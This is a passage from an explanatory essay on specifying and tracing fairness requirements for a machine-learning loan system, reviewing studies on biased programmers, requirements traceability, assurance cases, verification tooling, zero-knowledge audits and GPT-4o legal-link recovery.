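The models in these tests are now well behind the best available. Newer ones would probably write clearer requirements and omit fewer obvious ones, but they would still be working from a description of the system. If the lender's description leaves out what refused applicants experience, someone has to ask the applicants.

### From better requirements to a fairer system

All of these studies stop at what people or models wrote, said or ranked. One large experiment did measure the resulting software, although it tested reminders and guidance instead of an elicitation method. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, had about 400 machine learning engineers, most of them bootcamp students, write programs that predicted people's maths scores from details in a job application. The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

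- The first got training data that did not properly represent the population.
- The second got representative data.
- The third got the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth got the flawed data, the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting the problem.

The researchers then checked the programs' predictions for 20,000 people against their real scores. They also tested whether changing only a person's gender changed the prediction.

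Better data did the most to reduce bias. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. Cowgill and colleagues also found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased programs, which is a reason for caution about the diversity experiment. However, men's errors tended to resemble other men's, so averaging the predictions of a man's program and a woman's program improved accuracy.

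An ethics card is partly a reminder and partly a guide, so these results suggest that cards alone may do little for the finished system. The results are more encouraging for methods that lead a team to demand better data. Unlike a reminder, an elicitation method can also produce an acceptance criterion that testers can check the software against, but the experiment did not cover such criteria.

An experiment could test whether the elicitation method changes how the finished system treats loan applicants. Researchers would give several dozen teams the same loan records and the same amount of time to build a system. Some teams would use ordinary interviews, some would use ECCOLA cards that include fairness, and others would use the cards and also write and run an acceptance test for each ethical story. Auditors who did not know each team's method would then compare wrongful refusals across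 applicant groups and check whether refused applicants received the real reasons.

Half the teams should build from their own requirements and half from another team's. If the cards helped only people who took part in the discussion, the benefit would come from raising awareness and could disappear when those people left the project. If teams that inherited the requirements also built fairer software, the benefit would come from the written requirements.

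## Can a requirement be traced from principle to running system?

A team that inherits a fairness requirement needs to know where it came from and whether the software still meets it. For the lender's limit of two percentage points, this means tracing back to the meeting where someone chose it and the law behind it, and forward to the model, the tests and the figures from daily operation.

### Why links to sources disappear

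In *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem*, Gotel and Finkelstein (1994) examined why traceability kept failing although many tools claimed to support it. Over a year, they studied more than 100 practitioners through focus groups, questionnaires, interviews and observation, and reviewed over 100 tools and research products. They divided a requirement's life into the period before it enters the specification, when statements from different people merge into a single requirement, and the period after, when developers turn it into design, code and tests.

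Most of the problems that practitioners blamed on poor traceability came from the earlier period, but the tools mainly covered the later one. The main reason was a conflict between the people who could record a requirement's source and the people who would need it. An analyst who writes up a meeting does extra work for little gain, and the benefit goes to a developer who may join years later. Managers treated this work as optional, so it got too little time and staff. People also cared less about sources once the client had signed off the specification.

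Better record-keeping solves only part of the problem. Some knowledge is tacit, and a record may be out of date or impossible to find. The people who need the information can't specify in advance what they will want to know. They therefore ask colleagues, which fails if the right one has left. Gotel and Finkelstein doubted that technology alone could solve a problem with social causes.

Their focus groups all came from one British company, and the study is more than 30 years old, but none of these causes depends on the technology of the time. Losing the source of a requirement is especially harmful when the requirement is about fairness. A developer who finds a limit of two points in a test can't work out from the code why the team chose that limit over one point or five, or why it compared wrongful refusals instead of approval rates.

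### What a learned system adds

If analysts write the loan rules by hand, a trace can lead from a requirement to particular lines of code and a test. For a trained model, it has to lead to a version of the dataset and a training run with particular settings.

Each of these links can break. If someone corrects 400 repayment records and saves the file under its old name, the trace leads to data the model wasn't trained on. A test result applies only to the model version the team tested. A monitor counts the decisions of whichever model is running, so a yearly graph may combine the decisions of two models without showing the change. The team also has to record the cut-off, since changing it alone can widen the gap between women and men.

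### One requirement from end to end

The lender's trace for its requirement on wrongful refusals might look like this:

| Part of the trace | Record |
|---|---|
| Principle | Fairness: a reliable borrower's sex shall not affect the chance of a loan |
| Legal source | The EU ban on sex discrimination in access to services |
| Stakeholder source | Workshop notes of 4 March, in which a loan officer reports that the software seems to refuse part-time workers, mostly women, more often; decision record of 18 March with the reasons for the limit |
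| Requirement | Among applicants in the test sample who repaid, the software shall refuse women and men at similar rates |
| Measure and threshold | Difference between the two rates of wrongful refusal; at most two percentage points |
| Training data | Loan records, version 7 |
| Model | Model 4, training run 31, cut-off at 8% risk |
| Test dataset | Loans granted at random, version 2, with 1,750 women and 1,800 men who repaid |
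| Test result | The software refused 168 of the women (9.6%) and 148 of the men (8.2%), a gap of 1.4 points; passed |
| Monitor | Monthly approval rates for women and men with similar finances, after loan officers' review; alert above two points |
| Responsible person | The head of credit risk, by name, who approves each release and answers each alert |

The monitor compares approval rates, which the lender can see every month, rather than wrongful refusals. An alert is therefore a reason to run the test and look at the officers' decisions, not proof that the software has failed the requirement.

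A year later, the lender retrains the model on newer records. The team doesn't have to start again, but it has to go through the trace:

| Part of the trace | What to do for model 5 |
|---|---|
| Principle, sources, requirement and threshold | Keep them, unless the law or the lender's policy has changed |
| Training data | Record version 8 and check that it contains no loans from the test dataset |
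| Model | Record the new training run and check that the 8% cut-off still suits the new risk estimates |
| Test dataset | Check that borrowers' circumstances haven't changed too much since the lender collected it |
| Test result | Run the test again |
| Monitor | Start a new series on the day model 5 goes into use |
| Responsible person | Check who holds the post now and get a new approval |

The check on the training data is easy to forget. The loans the lender granted at random are among its newest records. If version 8 includes them, model 5 will have trained on its own test cases, and the result will probably look better than it should.

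Suppose model 5 refuses 206 of the 1,750 women (11.8%) and 158 of the 1,800 men (8.8%). The gap is now 3.0 percentage points, so the model fails. A team whose records contained only the words "fairness test passed" might have released it.

After retraining the model, the lender has to repeat its test of whether refusal letters give the real reasons for the model's decisions. But the test in which 100 people read a letter may still be valid if the wording and the kinds of reasons haven't changed.

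### Templates and documentation

In *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements*, Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski (2025) propose combining two existing methods. PerSpecML guides a team through 60 concerns related to 28 tasks in machine learning projects. AMDiRE then gives each resulting requirement a fixed place in one of three documents, which cover why the system is needed, what it must do and how it will work.

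In their example of a hypothetical hiring platform, one entry in the first document reads, "The system must comply with EU AI Act requirements." An auditor couldn't trace that entry to a particular article or test it, so giving a requirement a fixed place doesn't make it traceable. The paper sets out a vision, and the researchers haven't tested the combined method on a project.

Other documents describe the data and the model, and *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) summarises the best-known kinds. Datasheets give key information about a dataset. Model cards report how a trained model performs under various conditions and where people should use it. FactSheets are suppliers' declarations about an AI service. The lender's datasheet could record that only 30% of past loans went to women, and its model card could report wrongful refusals separately for women and men.

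Zhou and Chen consider these documents essential to stakeholders but object that the documents give developers little guidance on fixing the problems they reveal. Zhou and Chen report no test of whether the documents change what teams build. The documents also need identifiers that connect them to requirements. Without identifiers, a reader of the model card would see a gap of 1.4 points but not know that the lender had promised to keep it below two points.

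### Assurance cases

Safety engineers in fields such as aviation use assurance cases, which consist of a claim, evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. The lender's claim might be that its software wrongly refuses women and men at nearly the same rate. The evidence would be the test result, and the argument would be that the lender chose the borrowers in the test at random, so they represent all applicants.

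A trace connects a test to a requirement but doesn't include an argument that the test shows the requirement is met. The lender deliberately kept its random loans small, and someone who repays €500 might not repay €10,000. In an assurance case, the lender has to defend the assumption that small loans are a good guide to large ones, so a reviewer can challenge it.

Zhou and Chen adapt assurance cases to ethics by starting from what could go wrong. One possible loss is that the system can't explain an outcome in a way users understand. A wrong explanation is a hazard that could lead to this loss, and it might result from an unsuitable method or inappropriate data. They then derive the constraint that the system must not give a wrong explanation, followed by design recommendations and requirements. Each requirement has a verification method, and identifiers connect the steps from requirement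 to loss.

A principle can be linked to the running system at every step even if its content is lost between steps. For example, one of the final requirements is that the system should display how faithful its explanations are. A system that displayed a very low score would meet this requirement while giving people wrong explanations.

Zhou and Chen built a web platform for such cases and applied it to one system, which shortlists job applicants. The supplier answers questions and provides data for calculating fairness and explainability measures. Ethics experts and regulators comment on the answers until they are satisfied. Zhou and Chen present this as evidence that the approach is effective, but they don't report how many problems it uncovered or compare it with another method.

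### Specifications that software can check

People forget to update links, so some researchers want software to do it. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) presents VNVSPEC, an open-source tool that stores requirements as structured data beside the program code. Each requirement has an identifier, a reason, acceptance criteria and a method of verification. When developers run their tests, the tool attaches each result to its requirement as a pass, a fail or inconclusive. By default, one failure makes the overall verdict a fail, and a missing planned test leaves it inconclusive. These records could help a lender produce the dated, signed test reports that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

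The researchers tested VNVSPEC on its own specification of 36 requirements and on artificial specifications of up to 10,000. It was fast enough to use on specifications of ordinary size at every code change. All 36 requirements eventually had passing evidence, but the project's records up to that release contain no example of these checks blocking a faulty change.

The researchers also planted defects in the 36 requirements to test the tool's wording checker. It detected every missing acceptance criterion. When they added the words "fast and user-friendly", it raised a warning in 17 cases, and only because of the word "and". It could therefore easily miss a vague word such as "fair".

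A more serious weakness is that test results in VNVSPEC never expire, even when a model is retrained. The tool also doesn't detect outdated links, although two older tools do. The lender could rerun its fairness calculation automatically for model 5, but it can't recruit 100 people to read letters after every change. The old result of the reading test would remain a pass, even if the new model's reasons were much harder to follow. The components that connect VNVSPEC to trained models also record a pass by default without checking the acceptance criteria, so a team has to write that check itself.

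### Proofs that keep the model secret

An auditor may want stronger evidence than the lender's own records, while the lender may refuse to hand over its model. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) built a framework for audits that use these proofs. Their main example is a financial institution that has to prove its credit scores came from an approved model.

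The lender would first calculate a short code, called a commitment, from the model's files. Any change to the files would produce a different code. Software would then rewrite the model's calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications, $C$. With public input $x$, public output $y$ and secret information $w$, such as the model's weights, the lender proves that it knows a $w$ for which

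$$C(x, w) = y$$

The auditor checks the proof without seeing $w$. A second code, calculated from an approved set of applications, prevents the lender from substituting easier cases.

Scaramuzza and colleagues timed the process on one workstation. Proving one output took 0.4 or 0.6 seconds for a simple income model, depending on the cryptographic software, and 0.7 seconds for a small neural network trained on German credit data. The auditor's check took at most about a third of a second. The neural network normally takes about seven millionths of a second per applicant, so proving its result took roughly 100,000 times as long. Proving selected decisions for an audit is practical, but proving every application would take a lot of computation.

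They also tried five image-recognition networks with 0.4 to 3.5 million parameters, and each proof took just under eight seconds. The software had padded all five calculations to the same size, so these times don't show that proofs stay fast as models grow.

Any update to the model's parameters invalidates its earlier proofs, so the lender would need new ones for model 5. A proof also covers the committed files, not the service applicants use. A dishonest lender could prove properties of model 5 while running a different model. Scaramuzza and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose cars ran software that behaved differently during emissions tests. They recommend combining the proofs with technical checks on the running service.

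Their experiments tested whether a model had calculated its output correctly, not whether the output was fair. They also describe a separate system by Toreini and colleagues that verifies two group measures of fairness without revealing the model and can handle over 1,000 participants. A lender might therefore be able to prove that the gap between groups was below two points on an approved sample. Someone would still have to judge whether the sample and the limit were reasonable.

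### Tracing legal text automatically

Teams could try to use software to recover lost links between their requirements and the law. *Classifier or Prompt* (Etezadi, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2025) tested two methods. The first was a classifier that converts the meaning of each requirement and legal provision into numbers, then links pairs that are similar enough. The second was a detailed prompt that gave OpenAI's GPT-4o five worked examples and told it to find as many relevant provisions as possible.

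They measured recall, the share of true links that a method found, and precision, the share of its proposed links that were correct. The F2 score combines recall $R$ and precision $P$ but gives recall more weight, because an analyst can delete a wrong link more easily than notice a missing one:

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

The researchers trained and tested the classifier on documents about HIPAA, an American law on health information. They then tried both methods on new documents about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

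| Method | Test material | Recall | Precision | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | HIPAA: nine documents, 10 provisions | 67% | 49% | 63% |
| Classifier | GDPR: four documents, 26 provisions | 15% | 10% | 14% |
| GPT-4o with the detailed prompt | The same GDPR documents | 84% | 29% | 61% |

The classifier performed poorly on a law it hadn't been trained on. On HIPAA, two-thirds of the links it missed were pairs it had scored as too dissimilar, since laws and software requirements often use different words for the same thing. About 85% of its false links involved requirements that had no connection to any provision.

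GPT-4o found 211 of the 251 true GDPR links but also proposed 497 wrong ones. An analyst would examine only two or three provisions per requirement instead of 26, but most of them would be wrong. The prompt told the model to choose at least one provision every time, which encouraged false links where none belonged. Four simpler prompts from earlier research did worse. Two proposed over 1,500 wrong links each and still found fewer true ones. The other two proposed few links and missed most of the true ones. One of these failed mainly because it missed indirect links. For example, a requirement that each user's profile include a charging point involves personal data, even though it reads as purely technical.

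Some errors are harder to classify. One requirement was that a password database must open only if a key file is present. The correct link was to security, but GPT-4o added links to confidentiality and the right of access. Etezadi and colleagues consider both additions potentially informative. Confidentiality is a reasonable suggestion, but the right of access entitles people to see the data an organisation holds about them, which has little to do with a key file. An analyst who accepted the link to the right of access might believe the software already dealt with it.

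Abbasi, Ihantola and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reconsidering Requirements Engineering* that such errors can go unnoticed if people rely on a tool's suggestions and check fewer links themselves. Newer models than GPT-4o would probably make fewer mistakes. However, both laws used in the tests concern privacy or data security, and ten of the 26 GDPR provisions, including the one on sensitive data such as ethnicity, had no true link in the documents. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well software would trace requirements to a ban on discrimination.

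Automatic recovery also can't replace the records that Gotel and Finkelstein found missing. Software could link the lender's requirement to equality law by comparing the texts, but it couldn't trace the two-point limit to an argument on 18 March unless someone had written that down.

### Whether a complete trace shows that the system is fair

A complete trace shows that a team recorded its work, but the system may still be unfair, for example because the limit is too loose or the team compared too few groups. Even passing a properly run test leaves some doubt, because with the lender's sample sizes, a measured gap of 1.4 points is compatible with a true gap of more than three.

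Conversely, a model could treat women and men equally without any documentation. But the lender would have no reason to believe that it did, and no warning if the next version treated them unequally. A gap in the trace is therefore more informative than a complete trace. If there is no test result for model 5, the lender doesn't know whether model 5 meets the requirement, whatever the other records contain.

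To measure how much traces help, researchers could give several dozen teams the same newly retrained loan system, with planted faults such as a wider gap in wrongful refusals, test loans in the training data and a changed cut-off. Half the teams would get a complete trace, and the others would get the same documents without the links between them. Each team would have two days to decide whether to release the system and to repair what it could. Comparing companies wouldn't settle the question, because teams that keep good traces are probably careful in other ways too, which could also make their systems fairer.

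Auditors would then measure wrongful refusals on a fresh sample, including for groups that the requirement didn't mention. If the teams with traces found more faults and released fairer systems, the links themselves would have helped. If they found only the faults that the trace covered, traceability would help teams meet stated requirements but not discover new kinds of unfairness. A third group could receive a complete trace with an outdated test result marked as a pass. If those teams released the faulty model more often than teams with no links, failing to maintain a trace would be worse than not having one.
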